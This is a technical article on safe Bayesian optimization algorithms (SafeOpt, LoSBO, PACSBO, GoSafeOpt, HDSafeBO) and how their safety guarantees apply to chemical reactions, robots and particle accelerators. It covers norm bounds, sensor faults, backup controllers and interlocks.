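The valid formula is only as reliable as the value of B, which someone has to choose before the first experiment. There are several exact expressions for the RKHS norm, and Fiedler and colleagues looked through them for one an engineer could use.

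Some of these expressions calculate the norm from the function's exact values at more and more settings. Those values are unknown before the campaign, and in general the calculation gives only lower bounds on the norm, whereas safety requires an upper bound. Another expression, available for many common kernels, splits the function into waves and gives more weight to high-frequency ones, but a chemist does not know the frequencies in a peak-temperature curve before measuring it. The group knew of no realistic case in which anyone had turned practical knowledge into a number for B.

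Chemists know useful things about a reaction in advance, such as the heat of reaction, which limits how far the temperature can rise. But the heat of reaction does not determine how abruptly the temperature rises, so chemists cannot use it to set a value for B.

Choosing a very high B keeps the search safe but may bring it to a halt. Suppose a reaction's seed has a thermal margin of only 5 K, the thermometer has 1 K of noise, and the Lipschitz constant is 2 K per degree. The model's standard deviation before any data is 10 K, which is also the unit of B. The next candidate is half a degree hotter, so SafeOpt can certify it once the lower bound on the seed's margin reaches 1 K. Until then, SafeOpt can only repeat the seed.

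If the readings average 5 K and δ is 1%, certifying the next candidate takes 13 experiments with B = 10, 37 with B = 20 and 123 with B = 40. The Aachen comparisons allowed 20 experiments per run, so only the search with B = 10 would have certified a new candidate. This fits the table, where the share of runs that did not start rose from 30% to 68% when B doubled.

A compromise value is no easier to find. Fiedler and colleagues point out that it is not clear what "very conservative" means for the norm. A chemist told that B is 20 has no way of knowing whether that is high enough to be safe for their reaction.

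### LoSBO's rule and its proof

LoSBO keeps SafeOpt's method of choosing experiments and changes the rule that certifies settings. After an experiment at x_t with the measured result y_t, it adds to the safe set every setting x that satisfies

y_t − E − L · d(x_t, x) ≥ h

where E is the largest possible measurement error. The Gaussian process does not appear in this rule at all.

The proof is short:

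1. The measurement is wrong by at most E, so the true value f(x_t) is at least y_t − E.
2. Between x_t and x, the function falls by at most L · d(x_t, x).
3. Therefore f(x) is at least y_t − E − L · d(x_t, x), which the rule requires to be at least h.

If the two assumptions are true, the safe set never contains an unsafe setting, because the seed and each addition are safe. This guarantee has no failure probability, so violations are impossible under those assumptions.

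The model still determines which safe setting is tried next, but a bad model can now lead only to wasted experiments. Programmers can use a multiplier of 2, or change it halfway through a campaign, without affecting safety.

In the Aachen tests, LoSBO had no violations, failed to start in only about one run in 5,500, and reached the highest final performance. The absence of violations is little evidence of safety on real equipment, because the group calculated L from each test function, added 10%, and drew the noise from a range of known width. Both assumptions were true by design, so the proof already ruled out a violation. The performance figures are more informative, because they show that the simpler rule does not have to slow the search down. However, no theorem guarantees that LoSBO comes close to the best reachable setting. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it explores badly on some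 unusual functions, though they did not encounter any.

The rule also helps with processes that have many variables. It certifies a ball of settings around each measurement as safe, so the safe set is a collection of balls that software can search without a discrete list of candidates. A second algorithm from the group, LoS-GP-UCB, works this way. The group ran it on functions of two, six and ten variables, which would cover the Suzuki coupling's six.

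LoSBO still needs someone to supply L and E. A reviewer could check a proposed L, such as the claim that the thermal margin never falls by more than 2 K per degree, against calorimetry data, but would have nothing to check a norm of 10 against. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* suggests deriving L from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, and leaves practitioners to judge the assumptions case by case. The T2 Laboratories explosion raises the separate question of whether real reactions have a usable L.

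E can be hard to choose even when the sensor works properly. Many instruments have noise that roughly follows a bell curve, which has no strict maximum. If E is three standard deviations, about one reading in 740 is too optimistic by more than E. Over 40 experiments, the chance of at least one such reading is about 5%. A single such reading can cause a violation, because LoSBO certifies settings from individual readings without averaging them. So in practice, choosing E reintroduces a probability of failure.

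### Estimating the norm from data

Abdullah Tokmak and co-workers, at Aalto University in Finland and Uppsala University in Sweden, object that L and the noise bound are usually unknown too, and that L is about as hard to estimate as the norm. Their algorithms instead keep the norm and estimate it from the campaign's results.

The first algorithm, which *PACSBO* introduced in 2024, starts with a small neural network that the group trained on artificial functions with known norms. The network makes a first estimate of the norm from the data so far. The software then generates many random functions that agree with the measurements, apart from noise, and vary freely elsewhere. It accepts the network's estimate only if this is higher than the average norm of the random functions plus a margin for sampling error. Otherwise, the software generates more functions and eventually raises the estimate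 by a safety factor.

More data makes the result less conservative. For a function with a true norm of 1, the lowest bound the algorithm would accept was 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

Under PACSBO's theorem, the bound is high enough with a stated probability if the true norm is no larger than the average norm of all the random functions the software could generate. The paper concedes that some functions break this condition, especially those with a very large norm when there are few measurements. It also leaves to future work the proof that the whole search is safe.

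*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, which members of the same group published in 2025, supplies such a proof under a different assumption. It assumes that the true function's norm is another random draw from the distribution that produced the simulated functions' norms. The algorithm generates 1,000 of these functions, sets aside up to about 78 of those with the largest norms, and uses the largest remaining norm as its bound. If the assumption holds, the true norm is unlikely to exceed this bound.

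The resulting guarantee is weaker than the 1% failure probability in the Aachen tests. In its experiments, the 2025 paper allows a 10% chance that the norm bound is too low and a 1% chance that the intervals fail because of noise. The chance of a safe campaign is therefore at least 0.9 × 0.99, or 89.1%. This figure holds with 99% confidence, because the simulated functions are a random sample. A laboratory could choose a lower risk, but that would raise the norm bound and slow the search.

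Experiments give the method limited support. The bound was too low on 2 of 200 artificial functions, well within the 10% allowance. But the test functions were generated in much the same way as the simulated ones, so the central assumption was already more or less true. On another function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt with B = 25 did not find the best setting in the experiments available, and SafeOpt with B = 1 tried unsafe settings. The new algorithm found the best setting without a violation. Both papers also report tuning the controller of a real Furuta pendulum, which a motor-driven arm balances upright, without a failure. Those were single campaigns of 15 and 30 experiments, too few to estimate a failure rate with much confidence.

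Both algorithms also estimate separate norms for smaller regions around the tested settings. A function is often roughest at unsafe settings, and a search that avoids them can take larger steps because its bound does not need to cover them. But the smaller regions still include untested settings, so the same assumption must hold in each one.

The main difficulty with any estimate of the norm is that it uses no data from untried settings, where the danger is. Suppose the peak temperature rises gently with bath temperature up to 60 °C, and a second reaction starts at 62 °C. The measurements up to 60 °C would be the same with or without the second reaction, and so would the estimated norm, even though the true norms may be very different. Each method therefore has to make an assumption about the untested region.

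| Method | Assumption about untested settings | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Real-β-SafeOpt | The norm over the whole range is at most B, and the function changes by at most L per unit of distance | Two numbers that the user supplies |
| LoSBO | The function changes by at most L per unit of distance | One number that the user supplies |
| PACSBO | The true norm is no larger than the average norm of random functions that fit the data | The recipe for generating random functions |
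| The 2025 algorithm | The true norm is a random draw from the same distribution as the simulated norms | The recipe for generating random functions |

The recipes contain choices that are hard to check against chemistry, such as the maximum size of the random functions' coefficients. *PACSBO* reports a test in which the coefficients were deliberately set so low that the random functions were smoother than the true one. The algorithm still avoided unsafe settings, apparently because the neural network's estimate was good, but the theorem gave no useful protection.

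The 2025 paper acknowledges that its own assumption "implies a sampling oracle", meaning that the user would need access to the process by which nature produces functions. It describes the approach as essentially Bayesian, so the guarantee depends on a prior belief about which functions are likely. That may be acceptable for a laboratory that has studied hundreds of similar reactions. With a new type of reaction, there is little evidence to support the belief, and this is also when a chemist's objection would be most valuable.

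### Measurement errors that break the noise assumption

LoSBO requires every measurement error to be smaller than E. Real-β-SafeOpt requires errors that average zero and are rarely much larger than R. The noise in the Aachen tests averaged zero and was independent between measurements, so the tests provide no evidence about faulty sensors. However, LoSBO's rule is simple enough that we can calculate what various faults would do.

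The first case is a constant bias. The reaction is the one from the SafeOpt example, whose thermal margin falls by 1.2 K per degree and reaches zero at 65 °C. L is still 2 K per degree, the candidates are half a degree apart, and E is 1 K. To keep the example simple, there is no random noise, and the software always runs the hottest setting it has certified. With an accurate thermometer, the search stops at 63.5 °C. If the thermometer always reads 5 K too low, every margin looks 5 K larger than it is, and the search goes as follows.

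| Bath temperature | True margin | Measured margin | Hottest certified setting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 °C | 30.0 K | 35.0 K | 57 °C |
| 57 °C | 9.6 K | 14.6 K | 63.5 °C |
| 63.5 °C | 1.8 K | 6.8 K | 66 °C |
| 66 °C | −1.2 K | 3.8 K | 67 °C |
| 67 °C | −2.4 K | 2.6 K | 67.5 °C |
| 67.5 °C | −3.0 K | 2.0 K | 68 °C |
| 68 °C | −3.6 K | 1.4 K | 68 °C |

Four of the seven experiments break the limit, although every measured margin is positive.

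The proof also shows that with a bias of b, the true value at the tested setting is at least y_t − E − b. A certified setting can therefore be past the threshold by at most b, which is 5 K here. A laboratory that knows the largest bias its thermometers can have could allow for it by moving the threshold or raising E. With E = 6 K, the search with the biased thermometer stops at 63.5 °C again, but a search with an accurate thermometer stops at 59.5 °C, four degrees lower than necessary.

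Fiedler and colleagues set E to twice the noise bound in their own tests, for a different reason. Near the threshold, random noise can make a safe experiment look like a violation and trigger a needless emergency stop, which the larger E prevents. The larger E would also compensate for a constant bias as large as the noise bound, which is 1 K in this example.

Calibration drift is a bias that grows over time. A thermometer that drifts by 0.5 K a day is off by 5 K after ten days, and an unattended campaign can easily last that long. Fiedler and colleagues note that their proof also works if the error bound varies with time and with the setting. The software could therefore add 0.5 K to E for each day since the last calibration. The search would become more cautious every day until someone recalibrated the thermometer, so this version of the method would need a person at regular intervals.

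Saturation is more dangerous than bias because the error grows with the peak temperature. Suppose the peak must stay below 110 °C and the sensor cannot show more than 100 °C. The measured margin is always at least 10 K, however hot the reaction gets. After subtracting E, LoSBO still has 9 K left and certifies another 4.5 degrees as safe. In the same reaction, with an otherwise accurate sensor, the search would run experiments at 60, 64.5, 69 and then 73.5 °C, where the true margin is −10.2 K. It would then continue to the end of the candidate list.

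A blocked line can have the same effect. If solids such as the sodium bromide in the Suzuki coupling plug the connection to a pressure gauge, the gauge may keep showing the pressure from before the blockage. Software can reject readings that stay at the top of a sensor's range or never change, but someone has to anticipate each fault.

Batch effects change the reaction while the sensor stays accurate. Suppose a new lot of reagent contains an impurity that lowers the thermal margin by 4 K at every setting. The settings from 62 to 63.5 °C, which LoSBO certified with the old lot, are now unsafe. Like SafeOpt, LoSBO never removes a setting from the safe set, so it could keep running the unsafe ones.

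In this case the data can at least reveal the problem. If the assumptions hold, a certified setting cannot produce a measured margin below −1 K, but the new lot gives −2.2 K at 63.5 °C. A laboratory could program the equipment to stop and call someone at the first reading below −1 K, but one unsafe experiment would already have taken place. To prevent that experiment too, the laboratory would have to treat each new lot as a new reaction, with a new safe seed and no earlier results.

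## Quadrotors and robot arms, where every search starts from a known-safe setting

A safe seed can be hard to find for an unfamiliar reaction, but robot engineers usually have one already, such as a controller that works badly but keeps the machine upright. This makes robots convenient for testing SafeOpt. Newer methods still need a seed. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification (2026)*, for example, assumes the user can name at least one setting that satisfies every constraint.

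### A quadrotor tuned from a working controller

SafeOpt first ran on a real robot in a study by Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*. The robot was a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small drone with four rotors. The team tuned the controller for one horizontal direction and left the other directions to separate controllers. It calculates the tilt u that the drone should adopt:

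u = k₁ · (x − r) + k₂ · v

Here x is the drone's position, v is its velocity and r is the target position. The two adjustable numbers k₁ and k₂, called gains, set how strongly the drone responds to a position error and to its own velocity.

In each experiment, the drone had to move one metre. Overhead cameras tracked it, and the software scored five seconds of flight. The score was lower if the drone stayed far from its target, moved or tilted too much, or needed large control inputs. Both gains started at −0.4, which gave stable but poor flight.

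The list of 10,000 candidate settings deliberately included positive gains, which were certain to crash the drone. An ordinary Bayesian optimization algorithm would have started with both gains at 0.1, where the model was most uncertain, and made the drone unstable. None of SafeOpt's 30 experiments scored below the safety threshold. It began close to the seed, took wider steps through the safe region, and then concentrated on the best settings. The resulting controller was fast and smooth.

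The threshold had to be somewhat lower than the starting controller's score. The model is less certain about a neighbouring setting than about one it has tested, so its lower bound on the neighbour's score is lower. If the threshold equalled the starting controller's score, no neighbour would pass and the search would never move beyond that controller. A chemist whose only known recipe already runs at the temperature limit would have the same problem.

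Berkenkamp and colleagues describe the optimization as working without human intervention. This is true of the 30 flights, but people had chosen the seed, the threshold and the model's length scales. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one campaign, and the 2015 theorem did not cover it because the software used a multiplier of 2 and no Lipschitz constant. Leaving out the constant also gives up the guarantee about how far the search will explore, according to *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming (2025)*.

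### Several constraint functions at once

In the quadrotor study, Berkenkamp and colleagues counted a controller as safe if it scored above a set threshold. They reasoned that unstable controllers usually score much worse, so a controller above the threshold is likely to be stable. This works less well in chemistry, because a reaction can give an excellent yield while the pressure climbs towards the vessel's limit.

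The same three researchers dealt with this in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, which gives each constraint its own function and its own Gaussian process. If every constraint function gᵢ must stay at or above zero, SafeOpt certifies a new setting x′ when, for each i, some setting x in the safe set satisfies

ℓᵢ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ 0

where ℓᵢ(x) is the lower bound on gᵢ at x. Different constraints may use different settings x. Suppose the thermal margin certifies bath temperatures up to 61 °C and the pressure margin certifies them up to 56 °C. The safe set then ends at 56 °C.

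The failure probability δ covers all the constraints together, so a laboratory need not add up a separate risk for each sensor. However, the seed must satisfy every constraint, and each new constraint can shrink the safe set but not enlarge it. The theorem's limit on the number of experiments also rises, because the software has more functions to learn. A laboratory that adds sensors to cover more hazards should therefore expect a slower search.

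### Crossing an unsafe gap with a backup controller

Because SafeOpt moves outwards from its seed by certified steps, it never reaches a better safe region on the far side of unsafe settings.

In chemistry, a range of unsafe temperatures can lie between two safe ones. Suppose a pump slowly feeds a reagent into a vessel. A cold run may stay within its temperature limit because little of the reagent reacts, and a hot run may stay within it because each drop reacts on arrival and the cooling jacket can keep up. At temperatures in between, the reagent can build up and then react all at once, heating the vessel past the limit.

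Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, pointed out that SafeOpt assumes nobody can intervene once an experiment has started. A robot's computer can monitor its movements and stop a bad run before it does damage. GoSafe used this to test settings outside the safe set, but it was practical only for robots whose state takes very few numbers to describe. Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2023), in *GoSafeOpt*, removed that restriction. Their algorithm works as follows:

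1. It explores from the seed in the same way as SafeOpt. During each run, it records the robot's state, meaning its position and velocity, at every measurement.
2. It stores the controller from that run as the backup for each recorded state. The run was safe from that state onwards, and the robot's future movement depends only on its present state and its controller. The same controller would therefore be safe again from the same state.
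3. Once local exploration has finished, it tries the setting outside the safe set about which the model is most uncertain. It checks the robot's state throughout the run and switches to a backup controller if the robot strays too far from the recorded states.
4. If the run ends without a switch, the new setting was safe. The algorithm adds it to the safe set and explores locally from there.

The check in step 3 allows the run to continue only if some recorded state xₛ satisfies

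ℓ ≥ Lₓ · (‖x − xₛ‖ + Ξ)

for every constraint. Here x is the robot's present state, and ℓ is the lower bound on the safety margin of the run that passed through xₛ. Lₓ limits how fast the margin can change as the state changes, and Ξ is the furthest the state can move between two measurements.

Suppose a recorded run stayed at least 10 cm from a wall, Lₓ is 2, the arm can move at most 1 cm between measurements, and only position matters. The new run may continue while the arm is within 4 cm of the recorded state, because it will then be at most 5 cm away at the next measurement. If the backup controller takes over there, it has at most 2 × 5 = 10 cm less margin than the recorded run, so the arm still does not hit the wall.

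Sukhija and colleagues proved that all experiments are safe with probability at least 1 − δ, including those that end with a backup. The proof relies on SafeOpt's assumptions and two more: a known limit on movement between measurements, and constraints that depend on the state at each moment rather than on a running total.

They tested the algorithm on a Franka Emika Panda, a robot arm with seven joints, in simulation and then on the real machine. They compared it with SafeOpt in the first task and with SafeOptSwarm, a version of SafeOpt that handles more variables, in the other two.

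| Task | Campaigns | Experiments per campaign | Multiplier | Safe experiments, GoSafeOpt | Safe experiments, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target (simulated) | 20 | 200 | 4 | 99.9% | 100% |
| Follow a path (simulated) | 20 | 200 | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| Follow a path near a wall (real arm) | 3 | 50 | 3 | 100% | 100% |

The first task had two separate safe regions. SafeOpt stayed in the region containing the seed and hardly improved on its starting controller. GoSafeOpt found the other region and, with a target accuracy of 0.1, came within 0.007 of the best value from a grid search.

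On the real arm, the team tuned three gains as multiples of the manufacturer's values. The search started at 0.6 for each gain and could go up to 1.2. GoSafeOpt chose 1.2 in two directions and followed the path more accurately than the manufacturer's controller. Since 1.2 was the upper limit, the best value may be higher.

The 99.9% figure still means about four violations in 4,000 experiments. If each occurred in a different campaign, a fifth of the campaigns were unsafe. All the violations happened during local exploration, so they are not evidence against the backup rule. The three campaigns on the real arm had no violations, but at 95% confidence that rules out only per-campaign failure rates above 63%.

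The team also used a simulator to find suitable ranges for the model's parameters, then fine-tuned most of those parameters in safe experiments on the arm. Sukhija and colleagues concede that the assumptions are hard to verify in practice.

### What the backup would be in a chemical reaction

A robot arm heading for a wall can turn round, but a chemist cannot separate two reagents once they have begun to react. The backup therefore has to be an action such as stopping the feed, cooling the vessel or adding a substance that halts the reaction.

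Stopping the feed is the simplest backup, and how well it works depends on how much unreacted reagent is already in the vessel. Suppose reacting the full amount would heat the contents by 150 K without cooling, the vessel is at 80 °C, and the limit is 110 °C. If 10% of the reagent is in the vessel unreacted when the feed stops, the contents can heat by up to about 15 K more, which keeps them below the limit. With 30% unreacted, they can heat by up to 45 K, and the backup may fail. This backup isn't available if the recipe adds everything at the start.

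This example also shows why GoSafeOpt's idea of a state is hard to apply. A thermometer reads 80 °C in both cases, although the backup is sure to work in only one. To choose correctly, the software would need frequent measurements of the mixture's composition. The chromatograph in a typical self-driving laboratory analyses samples after the reaction or at intervals, which may be too slow.

The limit on movement between measurements is also harder to set. By a common rule of thumb, a reaction runs about twice as fast for every 10 °C rise in temperature. A mixture that warms by 0.5 K between readings at 80 °C could therefore warm by about 4 K between readings at 110 °C. The limit has to hold for the hottest state the mixture could reach, and the safe runs will not have shown how the mixture behaves there.

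GoSafeOpt gets its backups from runs that have already been safe, but an emergency quench is not part of a normal run. Someone would have to test the quench from the states where the software might trigger it, and the valve or cooling pump would have to work at that moment. Some hazards have no suitable backup. For example, if the limit applies to the total toxic gas released during a run, switching to a safer action does not recover the gas that has already escaped.

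Small flow reactors are the most similar to the robot. The tube Molins and colleagues used holds only 1 mL of material at a time, and pumps could flush it out with clean solvent. In a large batch vessel, the realistic way to reach a separate safe region is for a chemist to supply a second seed there.

### How slow searches lead people to loosen the rules

The quadrotor's 30 scored flights took two and a half minutes in total. Thirty chemical reactions of three hours each would take almost four days, and a search that stays near its safe starting setting for most of that time will frustrate the people paying for it.

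Better choices of experiment can help. *Transductive Active Learning (2024)* criticizes SafeOpt for expanding in every direction, even those already known to be poor. In the paper's tests, which included tuning a quadcopter, algorithms that concentrated on useful directions did better without violating the constraints. But changing a setting is easier than changing the algorithm, and anyone with access to the settings can do it. Four such changes are particularly tempting, and each damages the guarantee in a different way.

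A lower multiplier narrows the confidence intervals. With a multiplier of 3, the 85 °C setting failed the 110 °C limit because its upper estimate was 117 °C. With 1.5, that estimate would fall to 109.5 °C and the setting would pass. But δ would no longer describe the risk of failure, which Fiedler and colleagues found to vary greatly from one function to another.

Choosing a higher δ and recalculating lowers the multiplier without breaking the theorem, but the gain is very small. With a norm bound of 10 and the noise level used earlier, raising δ from 1% to 10% narrows the intervals by about 4% at most by the 40th experiment, because most of the multiplier comes from the norm bound. Sukhija and colleagues say that users have to choose the multiplier according to the task and their "appetite for unsafe evaluations".

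**A smaller Lipschitz constant** lengthens each step. In the thermal example, lowering L from 2 to 1.5 would move the end of the first step from 55 to 60 °C, which is still safe. Lowering it to 1 would allow a run 6 K over the limit, and the result at 40 °C would not show which reduction is safe. If L is too small, the laboratory has no reason to believe that a neighbour of a safe setting is also safe. δ does not limit this error, and LoSBO would lose its whole guarantee.

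Relaxing the threshold leaves the theorem valid. If the laboratory raises the limit on peak temperature from 110 to 115 °C, the chance that a campaign exceeds 115 °C is still at most δ. But the theorem no longer limits the chance of runs between 110 and 115 °C. Whether this matters depends on why the limit was 110 °C. If the mixture starts to decompose at 120 °C and the laboratory had allowed 10 degrees for thermometer error, the change removes half of that allowance. Raising the limit is most tempting when the seed is close to it, because the search then has almost no room to expand. A seed with a lower peak temperature would solve the same problem without changing the limit.

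Taking the seed, the starting setting assumed to be safe, from the literature avoids a supervised first run. The safety proof starts from the seed and shows that if the safe set is safe now, it will still be safe after the next experiment. If the seed is unsafe, the first experiment can break the limit. A published procedure may give the bath temperature but not the peak temperature inside the flask. A recipe that was safe in a small flask may also overheat in a larger one, because a vessel of the same shape with ten times the volume has less than half as much surface per millilitre through which to lose heat.

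All four changes can look like routine software adjustments, but each alters which experiments the laboratory is allowed to run. They need the same approval as widening the temperature range, and an audit trail that records only the range would miss them.

### HDSafeBO and the case for accepting some violations

Some researchers openly loosen the rule. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (Wei, Yi and colleagues, 2024) introduced HDSafeBO for problems with hundreds or thousands of variables, such as controlling the muscles of a simulated arm. Yanan Sui, who led the original work on SafeOpt, was also on the team.

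Their reason is that cautious methods are inefficient and can stop working when there are many variables. A finite list of candidates is then so sparse that the nearest one may be too far from the seed to certify as safe. They note that this can happen with more than ten variables, and in their test with 1,000, SafeOpt failed to expand at all. They also argue that experts often restrict the search to a range where a fair share of randomly chosen settings would be safe.

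HDSafeBO therefore judges safety by the upper confidence bound. If g is the safety margin, a setting passes when

μ(x) + β · σ(x) ≥ 0

SafeOpt tries a setting only if it would be safe at the unfavourable end of the model's confidence interval, whereas HDSafeBO requires only that it be safe at the favourable end. Suppose the peak temperature must not exceed 110 °C and the model predicts 115 °C with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. With β = 1, the favourable end of the interval is 110 °C, so HDSafeBO would allow the setting, although its predicted chance of staying within the limit is only 16%.

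The user chooses a minimum probability α that each setting is safe, and β must satisfy Φ(β) ≤ 1 − α. The optimistic rule needs a positive β, which is possible only if α is below 0.5. For a higher α, β is negative and the rule goes back to using a lower bound. A user of the optimistic rule must therefore accept that each experiment may be more likely to be unsafe than safe. The rule can reach separate safe regions without a backup because it tests settings between them that may be unsafe.

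In place of a promise of no violations, Wei and colleagues offer a limit on their total size. If V_T is the sum of the amounts by which T experiments fall short of the threshold, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

E[V_T] ≤ (1 − α) · √(C₁ · T · β′ · γ_T)

where E means the expected value, γ_T is the maximum information gain, and C₁ depends on the noise. β′ is a separate factor that grows slowly with the number of candidates and experiments. For 40 experiments on 50 candidates, with α = 0.4, δ = 5%, noise one tenth of the function's standard deviation and a standard deviation of 10 K, the limit comes to at least 550 K, or about 14 K per experiment. Even a much tighter limit would not distinguish between 50 violations of 1 K and a single one of 50 K, which could have very different consequences for a vessel.

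The probabilities also differ in meaning, because SafeOpt's theorem covers every function within the norm bound, whereas HDSafeBO assumes the safety function is a random draw from the model. A laboratory with an unusual reaction could therefore violate the safety limit much more often than α implies.

In the 1,000-variable test, 81% of HDSafeBO's samples were safe, compared with 77 or 78% for five other algorithms. HDSafeBO also found better settings, and its violations totaled 27 units, compared with 37 to 40 for the others. The gain in safety is modest, and about one sample in five was still unsafe.

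The team then used HDSafeBO with a paraplegic patient who had an electrode array implanted in the spinal cord. They started from 132 configurations based on clinical knowledge and ran 504 more trials over a month. Control improved for seven of eight target muscles. Three of the new configurations were unsafe because they caused large leg movements, though they caused no pain or physical damage.

This trial is the best argument for a looser rule. The team had said in advance that it would accept some violations, experts had already restricted the settings, and the violations that occurred were brief and harmless. SafeOpt would probably have been too slow to give the patient the same benefit. But Wei and colleagues say that HDSafeBO may make more unsafe choices in a completely unexplored problem, which is the situation with a new type of reaction.

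Other algorithms let the user set a budget of violations before the search begins. A reviewer can then approve a specific number, such as five failed samples in a campaign, whereas lowering a multiplier halfway through makes the actual risk unknown, even if the stated δ stays the same. But a budget makes sense only if the laboratory can tolerate every violation it allows. Five batches of impure product may be acceptable in the search for a better process, but even one ruptured vessel is not.

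Since each constraint has its own function, a laboratory could use the optimistic rule for purity and keep the strict one for peak temperature and pressure. Someone who knows the equipment would have to decide which violations would do little harm, and decide again when the scale changes, because a pressure spike that only bursts a disposable tube at 1 mL could injure someone at 10 litres.

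## Accelerators, isotope separators and plasma jets tuned on real equipment

A laboratory can tolerate a violation more easily if something else stops the equipment before it does harm. Large particle accelerators have interlocks that cut the beam when a sensor reading passes its limit, so a bad setting normally interrupts operation without damaging the hardware. A chemical reactor with a temperature cut-out is therefore more like an accelerator than a robot.

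Only the accelerator studies tuned real machines, so the evidence is thinner than the range of applications suggests. A study of an isotope separator, which Stricker and colleagues cite for an 80% reduction in violations, used a computer model, as did a study of medical treatment with a plasma jet.

### A free-electron laser, searched one line at a time

SwissFEL, at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, accelerates electrons to produce very short X-ray pulses. Its operators have to retune it often, and it has far too many inputs for SafeOpt, which chooses from a finite list of candidate settings.

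Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces*, avoided this problem with an algorithm called LineBO. It draws a line through the best setting so far, looks for a better one along that line, then repeats in a new direction. The safe version, SafeLineBO, uses SafeOpt to certify candidates in the usual way, which is feasible because a single line needs few of them. SafeLineBO can miss good settings when the safe region bends. In a U-shaped region, a straight line from one arm to the other passes through unsafe settings, whereas ordinary SafeOpt could follow the bend.

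The team tuned between 5 and 40 inputs on the real machine. One run of 600 steps took about 15 minutes and produced more pulse energy than the experts' previous setting. According to the paper, SafeLineBO kept to its constraint, but the text gives neither the threshold nor the number of violations. The abstract describes tuning up to 40 inputs under safety constraints, but the caption for the 40-input run lists the method as plain LineBO, so it is unclear whether that run used the safety constraints.

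The constraint was also mild. SwissFEL has monitors for stray electrons, which can damage its magnets, but the team could not use them at the time for technical reasons. The main limit was a minimum pulse energy, which protects X-ray users' experiments. In chemistry, this would be like requiring every run to reach a minimum yield. Such a limit fairly tests whether the algorithm can respect a constraint, but violating it would not have damaged anything.

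### A proton accelerator with 224 limits

The institute's High-Intensity Proton Accelerator (HIPA) is a harder test. Its beam carries about 1.3 megawatts, and stray protons can damage the machine. In *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022) adjusted the magnets near the start of the beamline to reduce total proton loss, subject to 224 limits on quantities such as temperatures and local beam losses.

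They rescaled each reading so that every constraint function had the same form:

g(x) = (reading − limit) / limit ≤ 0

A reading of 80 against a limit of 100 gives −0.2. Many signals have a warning limit below the level that trips the interlock, and the team used the warning limit where there was one. In the low-current tests, the algorithm also kept a 10% margin, so the model's upper estimate for a signal with a limit of 100 could not exceed 90.

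As a further precaution, the first tests ran at 100 microamperes, about a twentieth of the production current. Experts restricted each magnet to the range operators normally use. Some versions of the algorithm also kept each new trial close to the best setting so far, within a tenth of the normalized range.

The team compared safe LineBO with plain LineBO and with two standard search methods, Nelder–Mead and CMA-ES, which take no account of limits.

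| Method | Low current, 5 magnets | Full current, 16 magnets |
|---|---|---|
| Nelder–Mead | Over a limit at steps 2–4, interlock at step 12 | Not reported |
| LineBO without a safety rule | Interlock at step 19 | Not reported |
| CMA-ES | Over a limit at step 12, no interlock | Interlock, run ended after 50 steps |
| Safe LineBO, one magnet at a time | No violation reported | Interlock, run ended after 110 steps |
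| Safe LineBO, estimated best direction | No violation reported | No interlock in two runs |

The low-current results favour using a safety rule, since all three methods without one broke a limit. At full current, one of the three runs with a safety rule tripped the interlock. Pooling those three runs gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 91% for the rate of trips per run.

Kirschner and colleagues suggest two explanations for the trip. For the full-current test, they had combined all 224 limits into one constraint function, which at each setting took the value of the reading closest to its limit. Which reading is closest can change from one setting to the next, so the combined function can have kinks even if every separate reading changes smoothly, and this may have violated the model's smoothness assumption. Alternatively, because this test had no safety margin, a reading may have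 been so near its limit that noise pushed it over.

The confidence multiplier was also only 1, half the usual value. With no margin, the model's estimate implied about a 16% chance that a setting at the edge of the safe set would exceed its limit. The team recommends a wider margin and a shorter length scale after such a trip. At low current, the team had used 224 separate constraints and a 10% margin, but the paper reports no full-current run with that configuration.

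Interlocks also remove data. The protection system cut the beam before the software registered a measurement, so nobody knows how far the reading went over the limit. A self-driving laboratory would need a rule for handling interrupted runs. If the software discards one, the model learns nothing from its most important result and may propose the same setting again after the restart.

The 2022 paper also includes a test on SwissFEL, this time with 16 loss monitors combined into one constraint. It reports 10 inputs in the text but 24 in a figure caption. The team observed no losses, even though the comparison included CMA-ES, which has no safety rule. The search apparently never came near a dangerous setting, so the result is little evidence that the safety rule prevents losses.

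### Interlocks, operators and the moves between settings

With an interlock, the risk of damage depends on how often the algorithm breaks a limit and how often the interlock then fails. Suppose the algorithm breaks a limit in one campaign in three, and the interlock fails once in every 1,000 of those cases. One campaign in 3,000 would then end in damage. A tenfold improvement in the algorithm would be hard to verify, but engineers can test the interlock as many times as they like.

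This multiplication assumes that the two protections fail independently. At HIPA, the algorithm's constraints came from the same signals that trigger the interlocks, so a faulty monitor could make both fail. Stray beam would probably show up on several of the 224 signals, which reduces the danger, but a small reactor may have only one thermometer. If it reads 5 K too low, the algorithm will certify settings that are too hot and the cut-out will act too late, so the cut-out should have its own thermometer. A reaction is also harder to stop than a beam, because mixed reagents keep reacting after the power is off.

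The accelerator work also shows that SafeOpt's guarantee covers the settings but does not cover the moves between them. HIPA's feedback systems keep the beam stable, but they may not be able to follow an abrupt change. The software waited for them to settle before each measurement, and the low-current search took about one and a half times as long without a limit on step size as with one.

A flow reactor could have the same problem. Suppose it is safe at 90 °C with a fast flow and at 60 °C with a slow one. When the software moves from the first setting to the second, the pumps slow at once, but the bath may take several minutes to cool. During that time, the mixture spends too long at nearly 90 °C, a combination the algorithm never certified. A programmer can prevent this by cooling the bath before slowing the pumps, but someone has to notice the problem first.

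Neither accelerator study describes an unattended run. The 2022 algorithm repeats until a user stops it, and the operations teams supported the experiments. The software drew live plots of the predicted safe region so experts could check whether it looked plausible. Kirschner and colleagues recommend more cautious settings if the search tests points near or above a limit. They also warn that no method can guarantee safety if the machine behaves in a way the algorithm does not account for.

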